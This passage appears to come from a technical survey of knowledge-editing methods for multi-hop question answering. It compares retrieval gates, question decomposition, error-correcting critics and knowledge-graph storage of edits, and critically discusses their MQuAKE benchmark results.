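MeLLo's prompt asks one model to split the question, answer each part and check for contradictions. *PokeMQA* argues that these tasks interfere with one another, and that a few worked examples are too little to teach the contradiction check. The PokeMQA editor therefore takes the check out of the prompt and gives it to a separate gate, which consists of two small networks fine-tuned from the language model DistilBERT:

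- The first compares the embedding of the subquestion with that of each edit, using the same formula as SERAC's cheaper classifier, and keeps every edit with a probability of at least 0.5. If only one remains, the gate returns it.
- If several remain, the second network reads each of them together with the subquestion. The gate returns the edit with the highest probability, provided it is at least 0.5.

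Unlike MeLLo's retriever, this gate can return nothing, and the model then answers from its weights. When the gate returns an edit, the model answers from that edit without producing a tentative answer that could conflict with it. The slower second network adds little computation because the first leaves it few candidates. With all the edits in memory, the second network made an average of 2.7 predictions on the counterfactual set and 4.6 on the real-change set.

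The training data pair edits from MQuAKE with single-fact questions written by another language model, Vicuna-13B. No training edit has the same subject and relation as a fact in the test cases. The researchers used the sum of two rates to decide when to stop training. The first is the share of questions for which the right edit scores at least as high as every other edit, and a gate that does badly on it will miss edits. The second is the share for which every wrong edit scores below 0.5, and a gate that does badly on it will retrieve edits that don't apply.

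PokeMQA also helps the model write its first subquestion, which is often the hardest because the model has no earlier answer to build on. A program finds the main entity in the question, looks up its type in Wikidata, and adds that information to the prompt, for example that Messi is a human.

The table compares the two editors. In each cell, the first number is multi-hop accuracy and the second is hop-wise accuracy, both in percentages.

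| Editor and base model | Counterfactual, 1 case | Counterfactual, all edits | Real changes, 1 case | Real changes, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo, LLaMA-2-7B | 33.6 / 9.9 | 17.3 / 9.9 | 97.7 / 0.2 | 62.6 / 4.0 |
| PokeMQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 44.1 / 30.6 | 32.8 / 23.9 | 75.4 / 60.4 | 74.4 / 60.2 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 57.4 / 28.8 | 35.3 / 25.3 | 88.1 / 52.8 | 74.6 / 53.5 |
| PokeMQA, GPT-3.5 | 67.3 / 56.4 | 45.9 / 39.8 | 77.0 / 68.1 | 78.2 / 67.9 |

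PokeMQA has the higher hop-wise accuracy in every column, and MeLLo leads on final answers only where its shortcuts produce correct ones. On the counterfactual set with GPT-3.5 and one case in memory, PokeMQA reached a hop-wise accuracy of 49.0 per cent even without its second network or the added line about the main entity, compared with 28.8 per cent for MeLLo. Most of PokeMQA's lead therefore comes from the simpler prompt and the first network, though the test does not separate their effects. The second network made almost no difference with one case in memory, but with all the edits in memory it raised hop-wise accuracy from 33.8 to 39.8 per cent.

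### DeepEdit: checking each step of the reasoning

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, dispense with subquestions. Their editor has the model write its reasoning one statement at a time and uses each statement, in place of a question, to search the memory. The statement and the nearest edits then compete to become the next step. A candidate has to meet four constraints:

- **Conciseness:** it does not repeat an earlier step.
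- **Coherence:** it connects to the step before it.
- **Receptiveness:** it does not conflict with a stored edit.
- **Pertinence:** it is relevant to the question.

The language model checks each constraint with a separate prompt containing two positive and two negative examples. If several candidates pass, DeepEdit chooses an edited fact over the model's own statement, and a nearer edit over a more distant one. If the chosen step doesn't lead to an answer, DeepEdit can go back and try another, which MeLLo cannot do. The search stops at the first answer. Although the paper describes the method as a form of decoding, DeepEdit selects whole sentences without using token probabilities, so it also works with closed models.

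In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is on which continent the writer of *1984* died, and the edits make George Orwell die in Bucharest and move Bucharest to North America. MeLLo identified Orwell, and its next subquestion was on which continent he died. The model's answer was "Europe", and the edit about his death in Bucharest did not change this answer because Bucharest really is in Europe. MeLLo never searched for Bucharest's continent. DeepEdit selected the edit about Orwell's death as a separate step, which led it to the edit about Bucharest and the correct answer.

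Wang and colleagues scored only the first of each case's three phrasings, so their figures are lower than those in the original MeLLo tests and can't be compared with them. They also found that, in the version of the test set then in use, edits from other cases made the answers to 998 of the 3,000 counterfactual cases wrong. An editor that did everything right would have failed many of these cases with all the edits in one memory. The PokeMQA comparison used the same early version, so it is affected too. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of 2,002 cases without such conflicts. They also built a harder set of 429 four-hop cases in which every fact in the chain is edited. The results below are percentages with all the edits in memory.

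| Base model | Conflict-free set: MeLLo | Conflict-free set: DeepEdit | Hard set: MeLLo | Hard set: DeepEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 11.8 | 12.9 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 25.1 | 53.7 | 1.6 | 48.0 |

DeepEdit's preference for edits suits the hard set, where an edit is the right choice at every step. In ordinary use, most facts in a chain are unedited, so the same preference could cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by filling the memory with edits from other cases that did not change the answer. GPT-3.5 scored 55.7 per cent with no editor, 55.5 with DeepEdit and 54.2 with MeLLo, so the preference did little harm in this test.

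Removing the coherence check lowered accuracy on the original set the most, by 6.2 points, while removing any one of the other checks lowered it by 2.5 to 3.9 points. How reliable the checks are depends on the model that makes them. GPT-3.5 verified the constraints with over 90 per cent accuracy, and LLaMA-2-7B with about 80 per cent. LLaMA-2-7B's errors accumulate over several candidates and steps, which may be why DeepEdit helped it so little on the conflict-free set.

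### A chain that stopped at unedited facts

MeLLo always has an answer for each hop because the model answers before the retriever runs. An editor with a stricter gate needs another rule for subquestions that no edit answers. Singh discovered this when adding a loop to INLAY. The first version scored 5.0 per cent on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, compared with 22.5 per cent for a single pass without decomposition. In every failure that Singh sampled, the editor had produced no answer.

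The loop searched for an edit at each hop and ended the chain when it found none. In 277 of the 354 groups of questions (78 per cent), exactly one of the two or three facts in the chain had been edited, so the loop was bound to fail when it reached an unedited fact.

Singh changed the rule so that when the gate returns no edit for a subquestion, the model answers from its weights and the loop continues. This change alone raised accuracy on the same sample to 47.5 per cent. Returning no edit is usually correct for a subquestion, so the loop has to treat it as a normal result.

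### What the loop costs

Decomposition takes longer than answering a question in one pass. For a three-hop question, MeLLo must stop to search at least three times, and its prompt grows with each subquestion and retrieved edit. DeepEdit runs up to four checks on every candidate at every step, but Wang and colleagues still found that it generates answers faster than MeLLo, because its text contains only the reasoning steps. Both methods also depend on their prompts, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write new examples by hand before MeLLo can handle a new kind of task.

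Smaller models often can't follow those prompts. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, got such poor results from MeLLo and PokeMQA with a Qwen model that they switched both to DeepSeek-V3, a much larger one. Even then, and with only relevant edits supplied, accuracy fell steeply as chains grew longer:

| Editor | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
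|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 80.9 | 40.3 | 9.3 |
| PokeMQA | 84.1 | 61.4 | 16.0 |

This drop is larger than independent errors at each hop would produce. MeLLo's score on two-hop questions implies about 90 per cent success per hop, which would give around 65 per cent on four-hop questions. Longer questions must therefore cause additional errors, perhaps because they are harder to split.

Wu and colleagues' method, Reason-KE, trains a small model to work through a list of edits in one pass. The model restates the edits, selects the relevant ones and reasons from them to an answer. The training examples come from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Qwen2.5-7B trained with Reason-KE averaged 90.2 per cent across different chain lengths and numbers of irrelevant edits, compared with 38.7 for MeLLo and 48.9 for PokeMQA. *Reason-KE++* (2025) adds reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning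 as well as correct answers, and reports 93.1 per cent.

These scores should be read with caution. Wu and colleagues built their training data from MQuAKE's full counterfactual set of 9,218 cases and tested on the set of 3,000. They state that the two do not overlap, but Zhong and colleagues describe the 3,000 cases as a sample from the 9,218. If so, the model may have trained on its own test questions. Also, 1,852 of the 3,000 cases have an edit that contains the final answer.

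The test also doesn't require searching a large memory, because the prompt always includes the needed edits and at most a few others. A version that Wu and colleagues trained to output only the answer scored 92.0 per cent when every edit was relevant, almost as high as the full method. With the largest number of irrelevant edits, its score fell to 38.4 per cent, while the full method still scored 87.5. The written reasoning seems to help mainly with ignoring irrelevant edits.

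*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT2Edit, which searches only once, with the whole question. A model trained to reason over edits then answers. With each of three base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CoT2Edit scored about 92 per cent on the paper's MQuAKE measure of multi-hop inference. This is surprisingly high, since a single search with the *WALL-E* question would probably miss the Glasgow edit. The training data included 2,000 MQuAKE cases, so the model may have learned many of the test's patterns. The score also does not measure how often the search found everything the question needed. CoT2Edit took less than half as long to answer as EditCoT, an editor that uses separate models for reasoning and editing. Without the training, its success on direct CounterFact edits with Llama-3-8B fell from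 93.6 to 55.1 per cent.

### Newer models without a decomposition prompt

MeLLo's prompt was written when models needed to be shown how to break a problem into steps. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested whether it still helps. They wrote 500 questions from Wikidata facts as of September 2025, averaging four facts each. They asked each model for every fact ten times, then supplied only the facts it usually got wrong. They counted a response as correct if it gave the right answer and its reasoning included all the necessary facts, which is close to hop-wise accuracy.

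The table's middle column gives the percentage of correct responses when the model had only the facts missing for the question it was answering. For the last column, Feng and colleagues pooled the missing facts from all 500 questions.

| Model and method | Facts for one question | Facts for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MeLLo | 10.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, facts in the prompt | 77.7 | 51.5 |
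| Qwen3-8B, facts in the prompt, thinking mode | 73.6 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, facts in the prompt | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| o4-mini, facts in the prompt | 79.6 | 78.2 |

With one question's facts in memory, MeLLo did no better than the 10.3 per cent that Qwen3-8B scored without any new facts. Putting the facts in the prompt worked far better, even when most of them were irrelevant, but it did not work well for every model. Llama-3.2 with 11 billion parameters scored only 13.1 per cent this way.

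Oddly, MeLLo improved when the memory grew. Feng and colleagues suggest that explicit retrieval copes better with distracting facts, but that would explain a stable score rather than a rising one. Part of the reason may be that a small memory allows shortcuts. When it holds only a few facts, all from the same chain, a search for one step often returns a fact from another step, and the model may skip ahead. *PokeMQA* reports a similar pattern on the real-change set, where MeLLo's hop-wise accuracy rose slightly as more edits were added to the memory.

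The results for o4-mini suggest that a model that reasons at length before answering can split a question and pick out the relevant facts without being told how. GPT-4.1-mini did nearly as well without that extended reasoning. Qwen3-8B appears to do much worse in thinking mode, where its score fell to 11.2 per cent, but the scoring may be partly responsible. On mathematics problems from the same benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model gave more correct answers in thinking mode than without it (75.6 against 57.6 per cent), yet its score for answer and reasoning together fell from 49.2 to 7.1 per cent. The text that the judge examined may have left out steps the model had taken.

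Feng and colleagues' largest pool was also fairly small. Five hundred questions with four facts each need at most 2,000 facts, or about 25,000 tokens at roughly 12 tokens per fact. That fits easily into the prompt of many current models, so a store of that size may not need retrieval at all. A much larger store still does, and a search that uses only the original question will have the same trouble finding the later edits in a chain, however well the model reasons afterwards.

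*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also indicates what remains difficult when the facts are already in context. With full access to the source text, Qwen3-32B answered every direct question about an edited fact correctly, but only 81.8 per cent of MQuAKE questions that required a chain of current facts. It scored 97.0 per cent on chains of historical facts. When the researchers deleted the outdated text and had the model process the rest again, its score on current chains rose by 11 points. The model could evidently follow a chain, and much of its difficulty came from having both the old and new facts in context.

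## When the split does not match the stored edits

Decomposition gives the gate a short question about one named entity, but the model may split the original question into different steps from the ones the stored edits cover. No subquestion then matches the relevant edit, so the editor misses it even though it searches at every hop. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this edit skipping in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*.

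### Subquestions that are too coarse or too fine

Suppose the memory holds the edit "The president of the USA is Donald Trump", and a user asks where the current First Lady was born. The model may first generate the subquestion "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" This subquestion combines two facts, who the president is and whom he is married to, and the edit covers only the first. The subquestion is therefore itself multi-hop, and the gate can fail to retrieve the edit for it, as it can for any multi-hop question. If that happens, the model names whoever was First Lady in its training data.

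A subquestion can also be finer than the edit. In Liu and colleagues' other example, the edit is "Danse Macabre was created in France", and the question is about the political leader of the work's country of origin. The model may split this into "Who wrote Danse Macabre?" and "Which country does the writer come from?" Neither subquestion is about where the work was created, so the edit has no effect.

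MeLLo got the George Orwell question in the previous section wrong because its split was too coarse. Its subquestion about the continent where he died covered two edits.

Some mismatches are only differences in wording. *ALEX* (2025) describes a "semantic gap" between users' questions and the declarative sentences that hold the edits. An encoder trained on paraphrases can narrow that gap, but it can't fix edit skipping, because "Who is the First Lady?" is not a paraphrase of an edit about the president.

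Asking for the First Lady would work well if the memory listed First Ladies, so it is not a reasoning error either. Whether a split works depends on what the memory contains, but in MeLLo and PokeMQA the model writes each subquestion before it sees any edit that might match.

### IRAKE: searching before splitting

Liu and colleagues designed an editor, IRAKE, that searches the memory first and uses what it finds to guide the split. It works as follows:

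1. A retriever compares the whole question with the memory and returns the three most similar edits.
2. The language model picks the edit that would help most with the next step, or none.
3. If the model picks one, IRAKE adds that edit's question to the prompt without its answer. It also adds the worked solution of a similar past question, if its library contains one.
4. The model writes a subquestion, using the edit's question as a reference.
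5. A stricter search, taken from PokeMQA, looks for an edit that answers the subquestion. If it finds none, the model answers from its weights.
6. The model rewrites the original question to include the new answer, and the process repeats.

IRAKE also saves an unguided alternative each time it guides a split. It discards the saved alternatives once a guided subquestion retrieves an edit. If any remain when the model reaches a final answer, IRAKE returns to the latest one and continues without guidance.

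One test question asks on which continent Packard, a car manufacturer, has its headquarters. The edits put the headquarters in Los Angeles and Los Angeles in Asia. PokeMQA found the first edit, then generated the question "Which state is Los Angeles located in?" No edit matched that question, so the model answered California and then North America. IRAKE's first search found the edit about Asia and supplied the question "Which continent is Los Angeles located in?" The model then generated the same question, retrieved the edit and answered correctly.

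Liu and colleagues tested IRAKE on both sets built for DeepEdit, the conflict-free MQuAKE-2002 and the hard set, in which every fact is edited. The results below are percentages for LLaMA-3-8B with all the edits in memory.

| Editor | MQuAKE-2002: multi-hop | MQuAKE-2002: hop-wise | Hard set: multi-hop | Hard set: hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| DeepEdit | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
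| PokeMQA | 36.8 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 17.1 |
| IRAKE | 55.2 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 35.9 |

IRAKE leads PokeMQA by about as much in hop-wise accuracy as in multi-hop accuracy, so shortcuts to the final answer don't explain its lead. Part of the hop-wise gain may come from the scoring, since IRAKE steers the model toward the questions in the benchmark's own chain. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, IRAKE's lead on MQuAKE-2002 was smaller, with multi-hop accuracy of 46.8 per cent compared with PokeMQA's 34.7.

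The extra searching and rewriting take time. IRAKE needed 14.6 seconds per case on MQuAKE-2002, compared with 5.4 for PokeMQA.

### What IRAKE's parts contribute

The next table gives LLaMA-3-8B's scores when Liu and colleagues removed or changed one part of IRAKE at a time.

| Version | MQuAKE-2002: multi-hop | MQuAKE-2002: hop-wise | Hard set: multi-hop | Hard set: hop-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
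| Full method | 55.2 | 44.8 | 40.8 | 35.9 |
| No backtracking | 54.1 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| No similar past questions | 51.6 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 32.4 |
| Edit shown with its answer | 50.2 | 37.0 | 37.5 | 32.6 |
| No guidance from edits | 42.1 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 30.7 |

Guidance from edits matters most, which supports the view that mismatched splits cause many of the failures. Showing the model only an edit's question helps more than showing the question with its answer. Liu and colleagues argue that the answer, which is false, can seem strange and make the model doubt the edit and stray from the chain.

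The benefit of similar past questions is less certain. The library holds 500 cases sampled from a training set of 9,218. MQuAKE's full counterfactual set is the same size, and the test cases also come from it. Unless someone removed the test cases first, about one test question in twenty had its own solution in the library. This would not affect the main result much, because IRAKE still scored 51.6 per cent without the library.

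Finding more of the right edits did not always raise accuracy. GPT-4o-mini selected 62.6 per cent of the needed edits as guidance and LLaMA-3-8B only 55.8 per cent, yet GPT-4o-mini answered fewer cases correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that models more likely to question false facts interrupt their reasoning, for example by asking "Is Angri the correct capital of the United Kingdom?" They counted 335 expressions of doubt from GPT-4o-mini and 279 from LLaMA-3-8B. The difference of 56 is small compared with the roughly 170 additional cases that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, so doubt is probably not the main reason for its lower accuracy.

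### Whether the first search brings back the gate problem

IRAKE's first search compares a whole multi-hop question with single edits, the same comparison that failed in earlier sections, and it still often fails. Liu and colleagues varied the number of edits the search returns and measured how many of the needed edits were among them, again with LLaMA-3-8B on MQuAKE-2002.

| Edits returned | Needed edits found (%) | Correct choice of guidance (%) | Multi-hop accuracy (%) |
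|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 86.3 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 83.3 | 55.2 |
| 5 | 67.5 | 75.9 | 54.0 |

When the search returns the usual three edits, it misses about two-fifths of the ones needed. Returning more edits finds more of the needed ones but also gives the model more wrong options, and accuracy falls slightly when the search returns five.

But a miss does less harm here than at an ordinary gate, because the model can still split the question without guidance and search again for each part. In the *WALL-E* case, the first search should find the edit about the film's creator. The question then becomes where James Watt's employer has its headquarters, which doesn't name the University of Glasgow, so the search may well miss the edit about the university's headquarters. If the model then splits off the question of who employed Watt, the answer supplies the missing name, and the next search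 can find the edit.

A wrong match also does less harm, since it supplies only a question, not an answer, but it can still lead to a bad split. IRAKE's prompt lets the model choose an edit about something else if its form seems useful. Liu and colleagues describe how the stored question "Who wrote Danse Russe?" could lead the model to ask "Who wrote Danse Macabre?", in which case the guidance itself causes the edit skipping.

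Backtracking is meant to catch such mistakes. IRAKE treats a chain as suspect if guidance led to no edit, which is reasonable in a test where every case depends on at least one edit. But most questions in ordinary use don't depend on any edits. For those, backtracking would repeat reasoning that was already correct and increase the risk that the gate retrieves an edit that doesn't apply.

### How an early error spreads down the chain

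A mismatched subquestion can ruin every later step, and so can applying an irrelevant edit. *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* comes from. The model names Mozart, who composed the opera. The retriever returns a sentence saying that Saint-Exupéry wrote *The Little Prince*, and the model wrongly decides that this contradicts its answer. It then asks where Saint-Exupéry comes from and correctly answers France. The second step contains no error of its own, so checking it alone would not reveal the earlier mistake.

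For a chain of n hops, the probability that every hop is correct is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pₖ is the probability that hop k is correct if all the earlier hops were. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses this product to explain why small errors matter in long chains.

The previous section used a single success rate for each hop, but a hop succeeds only if three things happen: the subquestion fits the memory, the search returns the right edit or correctly returns none, and the model answers correctly. Even if each happens 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others and of earlier hops, a hop succeeds 0.95³ = 85.7 per cent of the time, and a four-hop chain 54.0 per cent.

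The independence assumption is often wrong. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long sequences of software operations, found that GPT-5.5 completed single steps 94.9 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35 per cent of twenty-step sequences, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the grading of long sequences did not recheck every intermediate step. Multi-hop accuracy also does not check every intermediate hop, so the product above describes hop-wise accuracy better than multi-hop accuracy.

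Errors can also cluster. In reasoning traces examined in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a step was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time after a correct step and 8.9 per cent after a wrong one. Clustering makes repair harder, because a chain with one error is likely to contain others. It does not lower the chance of a flawless chain, which depends only on how often a step fails after correct ones.

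### Checking the order of the hops first

Some errors in the split can be detected before the model answers anything. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (Simon and Ewetz, 2025) introduced CHECK, which has the model extract an ordered list of relations from a question. Each relation's input and output is a person, place or thing, and CHECK counts the neighbouring pairs in which the first relation's output is not the type the second needs.

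In the *WALL-E* question, "creator" turns a thing into a person, "employer" turns a person into a thing, and "headquarters" turns a thing into a place. This order has no mismatches. If the model put "headquarters" before "employer", there would be two, and CHECK would search for the order without mismatches that moves the fewest relations. If no order works, the model splits the question again with more randomness in its output. Simon and Ewetz report that CHECK improves accuracy by an average of 22.8 per cent over similar editors.

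A type check does not detect edit skipping, though. "Which state is Los Angeles located in?" and "Which continent is Los Angeles located in?" both start from a place and ask for a place, so both pass the check.

### Going back to an earlier hop

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, call editors that only move forward through a chain brittle, because early mistakes go undetected and uncorrected. Their editor, CARE, divides the work among several models. A planner writes all the subquestions in advance, with placeholders for the bridge entities. A selector then retrieves up to three stored facts for each hop and ranks those that pass its checks. Finally, a critic reviews the whole chain to test whether each fact answers its subquestion, each answer is the subject of the next hop, and the final answer follows.

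If the critic finds a faulty hop, CARE discards the fact used there, tries the next candidate and rebuilds the rest of the chain. It allows two retries. In one example, CARE first selected Greek as the official language of the United Kingdom, although the edits had changed it to Italian. The critic rejected that hop, and CARE switched to Italian.

Checking can also do harm if it replaces correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a simple condition for when a check improves a step that is correct with probability p:

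(1 − p) · c · r > p · f · b

Here c is the share of errors the checker catches, r is the share of caught errors it repairs, f is the share of correct steps it flags as errors, and b is the share of those flagged correct steps it then makes incorrect.

CARE's critic meets the same condition at the level of whole chains. With LLaMA-3-8B on MQuAKE-2002, 82.9 per cent of the chains it flagged were wrong, and CARE repaired 63.5 per cent of the failures it detected. So for every hundred chains flagged, CARE repaired about 53 and spoiled at most 17 correct ones. But the critic raised accuracy by only 8.6 points, from 66.0 to 74.5 per cent. If the published rates apply to the same cases, it caught between two-fifths and three-fifths of the wrong chains.

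CARE scored 93.0 per cent on the hard set, well above its score on MQuAKE-2002, whereas IRAKE did worse on the hard set. CARE probably did better there because every fact in the hard set's chains is in the memory. In MQuAKE-2002, some hops have no edit, so CARE has to answer them from the base model's weights, but its critic is instructed to accept only hops that stored evidence supports.

The comparison with IRAKE is also uneven. CARE uses DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than LLaMA-3-8B, as both selector and critic. On the hard set, CARE took 30 seconds and used about 7,000 tokens per question, compared with 14 seconds and 1,300 tokens for KEDKG, which stores its edits as a graph and does no such checking.

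### Keeping several chains open

Guo and colleagues reduce the damage from early errors in another way. Their editor, Tree of Editing, follows several branches of reasoning, so a mistake on one need not affect the others. At each point, it writes up to three alternative subquestions. It scores each subquestion together with its answer for relevance and usefulness, then continues from the best two at each level. When it has enough candidate answers, it chooses the one whose chain has the highest average score.

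A separate small model determines whether a retrieved edit should replace the language model's own answer. It specializes in classifying whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. If "no bearing" is the most likely label, the original answer stays; otherwise, the edit replaces it. When Guo and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B for this step instead, accuracy on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions fell from 53.1 to 38.1 per cent.

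Branching helped by a similar amount. Accuracy was 42.0 per cent with one subquestion at each point and one branch kept open. Widening the search beyond the standard setting, to five subquestions and three branches, lowered accuracy slightly, to 52.7 per cent. On a single graphics processor, the tree took two to three times as long as methods that follow one chain. The tree's advantage depends on the base model. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 54.1 per cent, just behind RAE, an editor that retrieves from a knowledge graph, which scored 55.3 per cent.

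### Replacing a bad subquestion

*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the editor discard a subquestion as well as its answer. Its planner, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, writes one subquestion at a time. EchoEdit answers each in two ways, by searching a graph of facts built around the edit and by giving the language model the edit as context. If the answers agree, EchoEdit accepts them. If they differ, another model picks the one that fits the edit better. If neither is valid, EchoEdit drops the subquestion and writes a new one.

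With Llama-3.1-8B, EchoEdit correctly answered 68.6 per cent of 3,000 counterfactual MQuAKE cases. The best competing method, DecKER, scored 58.2 per cent. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) introduced DecKER, which plans the reasoning path before filling in the entities. EchoEdit's score fell to 32.8 per cent without its graph and to 56.5 per cent without its planner. Shi and colleagues did not test it without the step that replaces subquestions, so that step's contribution is unknown.

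The table gives multi-hop accuracy in percentages. The results for CARE and Tree of Editing use LLaMA-3-8B, and those for EchoEdit use Llama-3.1-8B. The test sets differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Editor | How it limits early errors | Full method | Best competitor | Without that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Replaces the fact used at a faulty hop | 74.5 | 55.2 (IRAKE) | 66.0 |
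| Tree of Editing | Keeps two chains open | 53.1 | 48.3 (RAE) | 42.0 |
| EchoEdit | Replaces a subquestion that has no valid answer | 68.6 | 58.2 (DecKER) | Not tested |

None of these methods deals directly with edit skipping. Tree of Editing may happen to write a subquestion that fits the edit, but its scoring does not favor subquestions that fit. EchoEdit replaces a subquestion only when it gets no valid answer, and a subquestion that skips the edit often still gets a plausible answer, such as California. CARE's critic might reject California for lack of stored evidence, but CARE would then look for another answer to the same subquestion.

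CARE probably avoids most mismatches in these tests because Li and colleagues trained its planner on MQuAKE's own subquestions. They first removed any case that shared an edited subject and relation with the test sets. From the rest, the planner learned to split questions into the same few dozen relations that the edits use. A memory filled by many people over several years would not have a uniform level of detail for a planner to learn.

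## Storing edits as a knowledge graph

Most of the editors in the last two sections store their edits as sentences and search for the one most like the current subquestion. A knowledge graph stores them as triples, with each entity as a node and each fact as a labelled arrow from its subject to its object. The edit about the University of Glasgow becomes an arrow labelled "headquarters" from the university to Beijing.

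With a knowledge graph, an editor can find the subject first and then choose among the few relations stored for it. If someone corrects the same fact twice, the second edit replaces the first, because both have the same subject and relation. The editor can also follow a chain of edits from node to node, since the object of one edit may be the subject of another.

### Finding the entity before the relation

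*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a search through sentences failing. (Its first author, Shaochen Zhong, is not the Zexuan Zhong who led the original MQuAKE paper.) The question is about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO, and the memory holds an edit naming Parag Agrawal as CEO. MeLLo searched with the subquestion "Who is Twitter's CEO?" and retrieved a sentence naming Steve Jobs as the CEO of CBS Corporation. It then kept the model's own answer, Elon Musk, so the next subquestion was about Musk's citizenship. GWalk, the graph-based editor from the same paper, looked for Twitter among the nodes, then for a matching relation at that node, and found Agrawal.

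A sentence's embedding mixes its subject, relation and object, so a close match on the relation can outweigh a mismatch on the subject. The object adds noise because it is the answer, which the question does not contain. GWalk leaves the object out of the comparison and requires the subject and the relation to match separately.

Storing edits as a graph also makes it easier to return nothing when no edit is relevant. In one example, MeLLo generated a subquestion about where the film *Premam* originated, and the model correctly answered India. MeLLo then retrieved the nearest stored sentence, which was that Carnatic music came from Poland, and its next subquestion was about the capital of Poland. GWalk found no *Premam* node with a country-of-origin relation, so it kept India as the answer.

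### GWalk step by step

GWalk needs a language model, an embedding model and a graph that holds only edits. It answers a question as follows:

1. It extracts the subject from the question.
2. The language model lists the relations that lead from the subject to the answer, in order.
3. For the first relation, GWalk searches the graph for a node whose name is close enough to the subject. If it finds one, it searches that node's arrows for a label close enough to the relation. Both searches use a similarity threshold.
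4. The language model writes a subquestion from the subject and relation and answers it.
5. If step 3 found an edit, the edit's object replaces the model's answer.
6. The answer becomes the new subject, and GWalk repeats steps 3 to 5 with the next relation. After the last relation, it returns the current answer.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the first two steps with the question "What is the official language of the country where Karl Alvarez holds citizenship?" The subject is Karl Alvarez, and the relations are "citizenship" and "official language". For the remaining steps, suppose the graph holds two invented edits, (Karl Alvarez, citizenship, Portugal) and (Portugal, official language, Welsh).

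GWalk finds the node for Alvarez and follows its citizenship arrow to Portugal. Portugal replaces whatever country the language model gave and becomes the new subject. The Portugal node's arrow for official language leads to Welsh. No relations remain, so the answer is Welsh.

Without the second edit, GWalk would still reach the Portugal node but find no arrow for official language there, so the model's own answer, Portuguese, would stand. Without the first edit, the model would supply Alvarez's citizenship from its weights. Unless it answered Portugal, the second edit would correctly have no effect.

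GWalk's gate consists of the two thresholds, with no counterpart to MeLLo's contradiction check. Once both searches succeed, GWalk uses the stored object as the answer to that step, so a false match always changes the answer.

### GWalk's results against MeLLo

Zhong and colleagues compared GWalk and MeLLo on their corrected version of MQuAKE's 3,000-case set, which keeps one case's edits from invalidating another's expected answer. They put the edits for 1,000 cases in memory and tested all 3,000. With Vicuna-7B, GWalk answered 57.4 per cent correctly and MeLLo 14.6 per cent. The table gives the percentages for four base models.

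| Base model | MeLLo: edited cases | MeLLo: unedited cases | GWalk: edited cases | GWalk: unedited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 8.0 | 18.0 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.8 | 15.6 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.9 | 40.9 | 68.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.0 | Under 1 | 74.2 | 76.1 |

MeLLo scored near zero with Llama-3-8B mainly because that model failed to follow the format of MeLLo's examples, which has little to do with retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B gives a fairer comparison. As the memory grew from 100 edited cases to 3,000, MeLLo's accuracy on edited cases fell from 34.0 to 23.1 per cent, while GWalk's rose from 65.0 to 66.7 per cent. This is consistent with entity matching keeping irrelevant edits out.

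The graph does not account for all of GWalk's lead. GWalk also splits questions differently, asking for a short list of relations where MeLLo uses a long worked dialogue. A separate test on RippleEdits suggests that this difference matters. Memory held only one edit, so there was hardly anything to search. When that edit concerned a popular subject and came at the first of two hops, GWalk scored 85.7 per cent on Llama-2-7B-chat and MeLLo scored 45.1. Putting the edit in the prompt scored 85.1. Zhong and colleagues did not test GWalk's way of splitting questions with edits stored as sentences, which would have separated the effect of the graph from that of the splitting.

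### KEDKG: replacing older edits

Lu, Zhou and colleagues designed KEDKG (*Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering*) for memories in which people correct the same fact repeatedly. It also stores only edits. A separate model extracts triples from each edit's sentence, and another program links the entities to Wikidata entries and records their aliases, so that "U.S." and "United States" lead to the same node. Before adding a triple, KEDKG deletes any stored triple with the same subject and relation.

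That rule suits relations with one object at a time, such as a country's head of government, but not siblings. If one edit gave Prince a new sibling and a later edit gave him another, the second would delete the first.

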